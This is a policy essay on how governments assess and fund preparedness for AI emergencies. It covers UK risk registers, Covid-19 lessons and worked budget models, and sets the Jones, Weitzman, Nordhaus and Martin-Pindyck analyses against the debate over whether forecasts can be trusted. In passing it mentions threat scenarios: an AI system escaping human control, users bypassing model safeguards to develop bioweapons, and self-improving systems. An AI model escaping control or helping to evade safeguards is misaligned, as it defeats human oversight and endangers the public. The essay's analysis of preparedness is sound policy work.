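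Officials build their emergency plans on the National Security Risk Assessment, so a scenario that appears only in another department's register has no clear route into those plans. Officials take the consequences that many of the assessment's risks share, such as a loss of power, and work out the largest plausible scale and duration of each. The government then checks its 23 response capabilities against these planning assumptions. The classified assessment could still contain scenarios missing from the public version, since the government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the latter.

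The AI entry will also go out of date quickly. Officials update their assessments of acute risks several times a year, but the government plans to publish its next *Chronic Risks Analysis* by the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The current entry predates the sharp rise in incidents involving AI agents in 2026.

A slow pressure can also become an emergency, for instance if jobs are lost faster than a benefits agency can process the claims. Some officials consider such futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out possible courses for the technology. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off with widespread labour displacement and "severe risks". In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the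 technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress".

The five scenarios are better suited to deep uncertainty than a single worst case is. But they are a tool for policymakers, not a statement of policy, and don't by themselves require any department to show that it could cope with the worst of them.

### Covid-19 as a test of the method

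The British system has not yet faced an AI emergency, but Covid-19 tested it. Officials had placed pandemic influenza in the highest tier of national risks since 2010, according to the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). In 2019, an international index ranked the country second for health security.

The 2017 public register had one entry for pandemic influenza and another for emerging infectious diseases, which include new coronaviruses. Both scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood, but officials expected very different amounts of harm:

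| | People with symptoms | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza, worst case | up to half the population | 20,000 to 750,000 |
| Emerging infectious disease, worst case | several thousand | up to 100 |
| Covid-19 in the UK, to 18 November 2021 | millions | 166,730 |

Covid-19 killed more than 1,600 times as many people as the register's figure for a new disease, though the total was well within its range for influenza. Officials had anticipated a disaster of about the right size, but they expected influenza to cause it and planned for how that virus behaves.

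The influenza strategy included little about slowing the spread of a disease, apart from possible school closures and isolating sick people. It did not cover lockdowns, which became the main response in most rich countries. The government also had too little capacity to test for the virus and stopped community testing in March 2020.

Hilton traces the low estimate for new diseases partly to officials' habit of judging likelihood from recent events, such as the outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus that had barely reached Britain. Civil servants whom Hilton and a colleague interviewed still thought the 2017 figures were justifiable on the evidence of the time. But academic papers had already warned by 2017 that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. The head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team later told the Lords there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic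 meant influenza.

The UK needed more than a better scenario to be prepared for the 2020 pandemic. In 2016, Exercise Cygnus simulated the influenza pandemic that officials expected, and its report concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. The health service would therefore probably have struggled even if the pandemic had been influenza. Exercise Alice, held the same year, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. A participant in Cygnus told the Lords that Brexit left little will to act on the findings. One of the 48 pages in the government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy dealt with how to carry it out.

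The government also had little general capacity to handle a large emergency. Several departments had hardly planned for a pandemic because it was the health department's responsibility. The Cabinet Office lacked a unit strong enough to coordinate their work. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said there was "enormous difficulty" in getting the data needed to understand what was happening.

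Planners could easily repeat the mistake with AI. They might rank cyberattacks near the top of the register, prepare for a criminal gang that wants a ransom, and then face an AI agent that makes no demands and cannot be negotiated with. Offline backups and engineers on call would help in either case, but a plan that depended on identifying the gang would not help against the agent.

### The House of Lords' remedy and the government's changes

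The House of Lords committee found that the National Security Risk Assessment was biased against unlikely events with a large impact. It wanted the government to build "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with many kinds of emergency, including ones nobody has predicted, rather than concentrate on forecasting and reducing each danger separately.

This approach relies on different disasters having similar effects. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman suggested to the committee that planners could start from the knock-on consequences and work backwards. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm, a faulty update or an AI agent has shut down the grid. Another witness, Kristen MacAskill, proposed dropping probability from the scoring and instead comparing how bad an impact could be with how well the country could respond to it. Her proposal would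 suit AI, where the probabilities are the weakest part of any assessment. It resembles capability-based planning, which some researchers now propose for AI crises.

General resilience has limits, though. A government that prepares for blackouts still has to decide whether hospitals should store fuel for three days or three weeks, and to choose sensibly it needs some idea of how likely a long blackout is. Some needs are also specific to one danger, so general preparations won't meet them. In 2020, the country needed a test for a particular virus. In an emergency with an AI agent, officials would need a contact at the developer who could shut it down at any hour.

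In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) described improvements already under way. Vallance had told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer", and the assessment that officials completed in 2022 changed the time horizon to five years for everything except malicious acts.

The result was more mixed for chronic risks, which build slowly. The committee had complained that the assessment did not account for them properly. In 2022, officials removed them from the assessment, and they did not publish a separate analysis until July 2025. This made the list of acute risks more coherent, but for three years the government published no full assessment of AI as a chronic risk, while the technology was spreading through the economy.

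The UK government (2025) adopted much of the committee's language in its Resilience Action Plan. It continues to plan for each risk on the register but combines this with an "all hazards" approach, on the grounds that nobody can predict exactly how an emergency will unfold. The first progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), came out on the same day as the new register. It describes several changes:

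- A dedicated team looked for faults in the government's assessment of its own preparedness, covering all 23 response capabilities. The government had not done this before.
- Independent panels will examine plans for the largest emergencies, after a pilot in December 2025.
- Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, tested national and local bodies over three main days.
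- Planning for pandemics now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.
- Officials are reviewing the scoring method and considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes to follow from 2027.

Assessing several scenarios for each risk would directly address the failure of 2020. If the 2017 register had included a severe coronavirus alongside severe influenza, somebody would have had to ask how the health service would test for it. Three chief scientific advisers recommended using several scenarios to the Lords in 2021, so the change will have taken at least six years. Officials already split some risks, such as river and coastal flooding, but only where the effects or the planning would differ substantially.

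The outside checks are harder to judge. The capability assessment is internal, so the public can't see which of the 23 capabilities are weak. The Cabinet Office expects to publish a report on PEGASUS this winter. What departments do with that report will matter more than the report itself, since Cygnus also produced clear findings and they were not enough on their own.

Most of these changes respond to Covid-19 and to hostile states. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government is revising its "War Books", the plans for direct threats to the country that it last updated in 2004, and will hold a large exercise on hybrid attacks in 2027. The Cabinet Office gives AI one paragraph in its progress report, covering jobs, cyberattacks, deepfakes and trust in institutions, and promises to "continue to explore the challenges".

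The new register reflects some weaknesses that AI could exploit. Its seven additions include cyberattacks on the water supply, interference in democracy and a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. The list has grown from 38 entries to 95 since 2020. Some of the growth probably comes from publishing risks in more detail, but former national security adviser Peter Ricketts had already told the Lords that a list of 38 was not much of a guide to priorities.

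### The United States and Canada

The United States has assessed extreme risks that British officials leave out, over a period six times as long as their longest horizon. A 2022 law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the worst global dangers over the next 30 years, including those from emerging technologies. RAND prepared the first assessment, published in 2024, which covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. But an assessment doesn't by itself give anyone the staff or authority to respond.

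*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith, Katzke et al., 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect, prevent and handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper identifies gaps and recommends ways to fill them.

Some of what they described is no longer in force. An executive order from President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the Trump administration told agencies to add AI to their existing plans for responding to cyber incidents and to involve their chief AI officers. That is an easy and sensible step for dealing with a hacked or faulty system, but it helps less with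 an emergency that doesn't look like a cyber incident at first.

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, argued in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that managing AI risks would strengthen American leadership in the technology. The argument partly responded to the administration's worry that caution would slow companies down. Preparing to respond conflicts less with fast development than most safety rules do, because training a response team doesn't delay the release of any model.

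California has gone further than the federal government did in its 2025 plan. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, which already runs responses to fires and earthquakes. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers those that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia's Medicare portal might not qualify.

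Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants rate each hazard over the next five years, and a "Future Lens" then covers how the risk will change over 30 years. Officials also measure the capabilities needed to prevent or limit the damage. A British assessment with a similar lens could keep AI on the main list and show both its gradual effects and a possible emergency. Britain would find it harder to copy the likelihood ratings for AI, because Canadian experts derive them from historical data.

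## How much should go to rare disasters and how much to frequent harms?

Spending more on the top danger in a risk register can still be a poor use of the next pound, so a finance ministry can't turn the register directly into a budget. Economists usually compare what one more pound would achieve against each risk. If the last pound spent on fraud avoids £3 of expected loss and the last pound spent on pandemics avoids £2, moving a pound from pandemics to fraud avoids an extra £1. The ministry can keep reducing expected losses this way until the last pound spent on each risk avoids the same amount.

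Each extra pound spent on a problem usually achieves less than the last. The first fraud investigators take the obvious cases, and each additional one works on harder cases. The next pound may therefore be better spent preparing for a rare disaster that has received almost no money, even if frequent harms do more damage in total.

### Dividing a budget of £3 billion

Suppose, with invented figures, that spending £x billion a year on a harm avoids this much expected loss:

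E × m × (1 − e^(−x))

Here E is the expected annual loss and m is the share of it that a government could avoid with unlimited money. The first £1 billion avoids 63% of the avoidable loss, the second another 23%, and the third 9%.

Frequent harms cost £10 billion a year. A disaster that would cost £2,000 billion has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, so its expected loss is £2 billion. If m is the same for both, it cancels out, and the last pound avoids the same loss in both places when

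10 × e^(−f) = 2 × e^(−t)

where f is spending on frequent harms and t is spending on the disaster. With a budget of £3 billion, the solution is £2.30 billion for frequent harms and £0.70 billion for the disaster, which is 23% of the money. Other probabilities give very different answers:

| Chance of the disaster each year | Expected annual loss | Spending on the disaster | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
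| 0.01% | £0.2 billion | nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% | £2 billion | £0.70 billion | 23% |
| 1% | £20 billion | £1.85 billion | 62% |
| 10% | £200 billion | £3.00 billion | almost 100% |

If the probability of the disaster is 0.01%, no money goes to preparing for it, because even the first pound spent on it would avoid less harm than the last pound spent on frequent harms. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because forecasters define a catastrophe differently, so they could support nearly any row of the table.

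The avoidable share matters just as much as the probability. If the disaster has a 1% chance but its m is a tenth of the m for frequent harms, its share of the budget drops from 62% back to 23%. An AI disaster could easily have a small m, since there is little evidence so far that any resilience measure works against AI. Nobody can count the AI disasters that a safety programme has prevented in the way that fraud teams count the payments they stop. The division of the budget therefore depends on the disaster's probability and its m, both of which are poorly known.

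Underestimating the probability of the disaster can cost more than overestimating it. Suppose half of each loss is avoidable. If the true chance is 1% and the ministry plans for 0.1%, it avoids £9.5 billion of expected loss a year instead of a possible £11.8 billion. If the true chance is 0.1% and it plans for 1%, it avoids £4.3 billion instead of £5.0 billion. The underestimate therefore costs about three times as much as the overestimate.

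For the same reason, a ministry that considers 0.1% and 1% equally believable should plan for the average probability, 0.55%, rather than average the two budgets. This gives the disaster 52% of the money. High estimates affect the result of this kind of calculation more than low ones, so a lot depends on whether the people who make them are credible.

In practice, some spending on disasters has to come in large lumps, because half a response team may be useless. The rule also doesn't determine how big the budget should be. In the example, if half of each loss is avoidable and the disaster's chance is 0.1%, the last pound avoids only 50p of expected loss, so the ministry is spending too much overall. If the chance is 1%, the last pound avoids £1.58, and the ministry should ask for more money.

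### Jones's estimate for extinction risk

The most developed estimate of how much to spend in total on reducing AI risk comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones considers only the worst tail scenario, in which AI causes human extinction. He starts with the value American agencies use when deciding on safety rules, about $10 million for each prevented death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average annual output per person of about $85,000.

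Nobody would pay this in a single year. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones calculates that spreading the payment over that time would take 5% to 10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during Covid-19, mostly because people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He argues that people have therefore already accepted costs of this size, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

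In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *Risk* is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending. *Value of life* is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of current consumption. Jones puts deliberately cautious figures into the formula. He assumes that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption, since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023:

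0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP (a country's annual output) on this one danger, without counting anyone not yet born.

Jones then solves the model, using the same kind of exponential curve as in the budget example. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.7 trillion a year in an economy the size of America's. That would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

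The jump from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from the assumed effectiveness of safety spending. The quick estimate sets it at 0.01, and the baseline puts it at 0.275, more than 27 times as high. Neither Jones nor anyone else has data for either figure. The spending curve is an assumption about how much spending improves safety, and a shortage of people who know how to use the money might well limit what the first few hundred billion dollars achieve.

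Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Each prevented death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
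| Future people, equal in number to today's population, also count | 29.5% |

All of these are enormous, but spending nothing can also be best. This happens when even the first dollar would do people more good as ordinary consumption. As a rough test, Jones multiplies three things: the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best spending is zero. The baseline passes easily:

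0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3 and society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the avoidable share, or the effectiveness of the spending, is one-fifth of its baseline value.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations, zero in 33%, and between those levels in fewer than 2%. Every government presumably spends more than zero but less than 1% of GDP on AI safety, so if Jones's assumptions are roughly right, almost every government is spending either far too little or slightly too much.

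In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on catastrophic risks, even without concern for the distant future. They advise democratic governments against arguments based on the welfare of all future generations, because these would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

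Jones's figures cover only spending that makes extinction less likely, though, so they are not a budget for preparedness in the broad sense. They exclude measures such as hiring spare caseworkers at a benefits agency. His model also leaves out fraud and job losses, which would compete for the same money. "Spending" in the model includes anything that people give up, such as income they would lose if developers slowed down, so most of it need not pass through a ministry.

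### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Jones considers a disaster of one fixed size, but a planner usually faces disasters of many sizes, with larger ones less likely. Suppose a £1 billion disaster has a 10% chance, a £10 billion disaster a 1% chance, a £100 billion disaster a 0.1% chance, and so on. Each adds £0.1 billion of expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the planner includes larger disasters. If each tenfold increase in size instead made a disaster a hundred times rarer, each would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the total would quickly level off.

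In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that this problem could be much worse than it looks. He distinguishes thin tails from fat ones. In a thin tail, the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme, so very extreme outcomes hardly matter. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly.

Weitzman argues that tails tend to be fat when people know little. A planner has to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and when data are limited, the true spread may be much larger than the estimate. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely. In the textbook case, it turns a bell curve into a Student-t curve, which looks almost the same in the middle but has far more probability at the ends.

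Weitzman combines this with the standard assumption that an extra pound is worth more to someone who has less. In the formulas economists normally use, that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. His *dismal theorem* states that the probability of ruin shrinks too slowly to offset the rising value of a pound, however much data the planner has collected. The expected value of one more pound in the future becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

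Weitzman, who did not take the infinity literally, removes it by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He ties the floor to how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If each person would pay 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 years, it is about 0.1%. The resulting finite answer depends heavily on a figure that Weitzman thought nobody could know to better than about a factor of ten.

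His practical complaint was about analysts who treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. British officials did much the same when they left the least likely scenarios out of their risk assessment.

Weitzman wrote about the climate, but included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible nightmares. He thought none was nearly as serious as climate change, though he admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth, and more about dangers with little past experience and no obvious limit on the damage. Loss of control over AI has both features, so his criteria suggest that advanced AI now belongs near the top of such a list. Fraud, by contrast, is familiar, and its losses cannot exceed the money people have.

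William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, accepted the mathematics but not its importance. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simpler version to show what the theorem requires. Let c be consumption. Suppose that near zero its probability is proportional to c^k, so that a small k means a fatter tail, and that an extra pound is worth c^(−α), where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected value of the extra pound is infinite only if

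α ≥ k + 1

A fat tail is therefore not enough. It has to be very fat, or people have to be extremely averse to risk.

To see how fat real tails are, Nordhaus examined falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of k were mostly around 4. For the worst cases, in which output fell by more than 70%, the estimate was 2.4, with a wide margin of error. Even then α would have to be about 3.4, while Weitzman himself treated 2 as plausible. This evidence is useful for wars and revolutions but less so for a global disaster, because a ruined country could still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them.

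Nordhaus also objected to the idea that an extra pound could become infinitely valuable. Under Weitzman's welfare formula, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. No society behaves like this; people accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive.

His other objection, that the theorem contains no policies, matters more for budgets. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not influence what a government does, however terrible they are. In the budget example, their m would be zero. Likewise, an AI disaster so fast and complete that no preparation would help should not affect preparedness spending, although it may be a good reason to spend on prevention.

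Nordhaus suggests testing how much extreme cases matter by repeating an analysis with progressively rarer events. A planner writing building rules for an earthquake zone might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance each year and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. The planner then lowers the threshold to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance stops growing, the most extreme cases don't matter much. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, the rarest earthquakes dominate the result and no best policy exists.

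Officials could run the same test on AI emergencies. The number of days of fuel a hospital should store probably settles quickly, since the hospital would run out of other things after a few weeks, but the amount to spend on preventing extinction may not settle at all.

Nordhaus found no case in which extreme disasters completely dominate the calculation, but he still thought they deserved careful attention, and he included "robotic enslavement" among his examples. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular mathematics. By then they disagreed mostly about whether extreme disasters should dominate the calculation or only count heavily in it.

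### Why governments can't assess catastrophes one at a time

AI is only one of several dangers that could do great damage. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake to assess each danger separately and pay for every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one of them. Preventing either costs 35%, so preventing each one looks worthwhile. But society would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have already given up much of their income. Once society has paid to prevent one catastrophe, preventing the other is worth 33% of what remains and still costs 35%. The best choice is to prevent one and let the other happen.

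A second threat can also increase how much society would give up to prevent the first. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other also threatened, because people would expect to be poorer and would therefore have more need of whatever they could save.

Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert each benefit and cost into a change in welfare, B and K, and choose the set of catastrophes to prevent that gives the highest value of

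(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of all the (1 + K)s)

In one of their examples, catastrophe X has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while Y and Z each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The possible choices compare as follows:

| Catastrophes prevented | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.28 |
| X only | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

Catastrophe X might be the one to prevent if society could prevent only one, even though the best overall policy is to prevent Y and Z but not X. A government that starts with the most worthwhile item on its risk register and works down the list could therefore choose the wrong set.

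Many small harms, like a few large ones, can be too expensive to prevent in full, even when preventing each one is worthwhile on its own. Suppose people would give up 2% of consumption to prevent each of a large number of small disasters, and preventing each costs 1.5%. Each measure passes a cost-benefit test, but society should stop after preventing 17 disasters if it is moderately risk-averse, and after only 6 if it is highly risk-averse. Paying to prevent many small disasters also raises the benefit that preventing a large one must offer to be worthwhile, so spending on frequent harms can be a sound reason to spend less on a rare one, even when both measures look like good value separately.

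Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative. The benefit of preventing each danger on its own exceeded the cost. With moderate risk aversion, society should prevent five of them, all except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With high risk aversion, it should prevent only four, adding the climate catastrophe but dropping bioterrorism and storms. People who strongly dislike risk care more about rare events with huge effects. Two governments with identical evidence could therefore reasonably choose to prevent different dangers, because the degree of risk aversion is partly a political choice.

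This matters little for small programmes. Spending £3 billion, about 0.1% of British output, leaves people hardly any poorer, so the ordinary rule works well enough. But it matters a great deal for sums like Jones's 15.8% of GDP. Jones notes that his model could also cover asteroids or climate change, but a government that calculated a separate figure for each danger and added them up would make the mistake that Martin and Pindyck describe.

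### Are AI risk probabilities too unreliable to use?

All these methods need a probability, but some researchers think governments should not use one for the worst AI scenarios. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for these scenarios.

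Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar past events, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The comparisons people suggest, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, don't help predict whether people would lose control of a highly capable machine. There is also no reliable theory from which to calculate the probability. Scientists can calculate it for asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics that links size to frequency.

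The remaining way to estimate the risk is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the estimates of relatively worried experts were still at least 100 times those of relatively unworried superforecasters.

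The gap is large enough to reverse Jones's advice. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the experts' median estimate is about 0.4% a decade and the superforecasters' is about 0.05%. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, the experts' figure would justify spending a little over 5% of GDP a year, and the superforecasters' would justify no spending.

A government also can't settle the matter by trusting whoever has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never gives a figure below 1%. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Yet reliably showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another. Common scoring methods barely penalize overestimates of rare events, but one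 of them gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says "impossible" and is wrong, so forecasters who are unsure have good reason to choose the higher number.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who work on AI or take up forecasting are more worried about the risk than others to begin with. They see reasons why forecasters might underestimate it too, but find these less persuasive and leave them aside. They think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict what people may do.

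*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, plays down probability forecasts and recommends resilience. Its main concern is what a risk estimate would justify once a government accepted it. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify extreme measures in a cost-benefit calculation, such as stopping AI development. The essay argues that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it favours policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

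Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that nobody can avoid making forecasts. She points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about its probability, but a vaguer one, and that people understand such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restricting AI development would increase the risk is a forecast too. She thinks numbers also make it easier to see how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

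The Ukraine example shows that such forecasts can be useful when evidence arrives every week and the question soon has an answer. It does not address the problem of rare events, where nobody finds out who was right. Her point that everyone relies on some probability is harder to escape, because a budget contains one whether or not anybody writes it down. In the £3 billion example, with equal avoidable shares, each way of dividing the money is best for a particular probability:

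- A ministry that spends nothing on the disaster is acting as if its chance were below 0.025% a year, or 1 in 4,000.
- If it spends a tenth of the budget, it is acting as if the chance were about 0.045%.
- An equal split corresponds to 0.5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that calculating the probability implied by a budget does not justify that probability. A low figure may also reflect a belief that little can be done, since the budget implies only the product of a disaster's probability and the share of the risk that is avoidable. One reader commented on their essay that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a probability of doom alone doesn't show. For AI, it is hard even to estimate what the risk would be without any safety effort, because companies make their products more controllable in order to sell them.

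Another reader replied that if nobody knows the probability, a government should check that its policies make sense whether the risk is high or negligible. This seems right, and it affects modest preparations differently from drastic restrictions. A ban on a technology places a heavy burden on people who may never have been in danger, so the government owes them a better reason than a guess. Training a response team costs little and restricts nobody, and a ministry has to decide how much to spend on it, even if the amount is zero.

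A ministry could publish, beside each budget, the probability the budget implies and the share of harm the ministry assumes is avoidable. Critics who think 0.045% is far too low or far too high could then dispute a specific figure. Planners can also use decision rules that need no probabilities, but they still have to decide which futures to consider.

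## Should likely harms come first?

Cost-benefit models leave open whether a government should put likely harms first, because the answer changes with probabilities that nobody knows. The case for doing so therefore rests mostly on other arguments, the simplest of which is that these harms are closer. Kendall (2026), in *Prepare or decline*, calls the effect of AI on jobs "the more immediate and pressing concern", compared with the existential risks that have filled recent public debate. (Liz Kendall is a former British cabinet minister who was responsible for AI. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

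"Immediate" describes when a harm arrives, though, and a later harm may take longer to prepare for. Kendall seems to accept this. In the same article, published on 30 November, Kendall asks the government to commit to keeping humans in control of AI and warns that the time to prepare for systems that improve themselves "is narrowing fast".

Kendall also gives a better argument for starting with likely harms. The most powerful models come from the United States and China, so Britain cannot deal with the worst risks through its own laws. A British minister can change unemployment benefits directly, but can only negotiate over how a Californian company trains its models. Most countries may therefore achieve more by spending additional money on harms they can address at home.

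This applies much less to surviving an AI disaster than to preventing one, because a country's hospitals and power stations are also within its borders. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

### Learning from frequent harms

A fraud team sees thousands of cases a month. It can try a new identity check in one region, compare the results with the region next door, and drop the check if it doesn't work. Suppose each new method has a 20% chance of working. A team that can try ten methods has a good chance of finding at least one that does:

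1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A government facing a disaster it can't recover from may get only one attempt, with a 20% chance of success. Officials can therefore correct bad spending more easily when the money goes to frequent harms.

But the same calculation shows why governments need to prepare for the disaster in advance. Mengesha points out that the institutions handling nuclear accidents and epidemics learned to coordinate over decades of practice, and that AI emergencies may be too severe and too fast for officials to learn that way. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect very rapid progress say that humanity might get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

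Officials get some feedback on extreme risks, because small incidents and exercises can reveal weaknesses before a disaster does. This feedback is more useful when the small failures resemble the large one. Even with frequent harms, officials learn nothing if they ignore the evidence, as they did with Robodebt.

A related argument is that governments should wait for better evidence about the most extreme risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because more observation won't reveal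 whether one will happen.

The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction doesn't work. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Currently unknown facts, such as a particular leader's intentions, could also settle that question. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect trust between citizens, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat the loss of trust as a serious risk.

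The forecasters' other example is Covid-19. In early March 2020, some commentators extrapolated from the growth in cases, while others thought a global disaster unlikely because most predicted disasters don't happen. Waiting for proof let the virus spread. If cases double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25. The comparison makes the case for worrying about AI look a little stronger than it is, since pandemics had happened before and nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligent machine. Still, it shows that a lack of evidence is a poor reason to delay when the harm grows quickly and the preparation is cheap.

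### Known victims and unknown ones

Many people feel that the state owes more to an identifiable person whom a government system has wrongly accused of fraud than to unknown people who might die in an AI catastrophe. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send money to prolong the life of one sick girl, but would hardly react if hospitals declined for lack of tax revenue and slightly more patients died. He was describing how people feel, which doesn't settle what a government should do.

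One reply is that a catastrophe in the next ten years would kill people who are alive now, including the woman with the letter. American agencies value a prevented death at $10 million. At that rate, removing a 0.1% chance of her death would be worth $10,000 to her, more than cancelling a false debt of $4,000. Removing a 0.01% chance would be worth $1,000, less than cancelling the debt. Neither result requires counting future generations. But no single programme would remove the whole risk, so the comparison still depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the government can reduce that risk.

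Known victims have a much stronger claim when the state itself did the harm. Someone who crashes into a neighbour's car can't refuse to pay for the repairs on the grounds that a charity would make better use of the money. Australia likewise owed refunds to the people it had pursued illegally, whatever else it could have done with A$752 million. A finance ministry should treat such payments as debts and leave them out when it compares preparedness programmes. This reasoning gives no special priority to future victims of fraud by criminals, who are as unknown today as the victims of a future pandemic.

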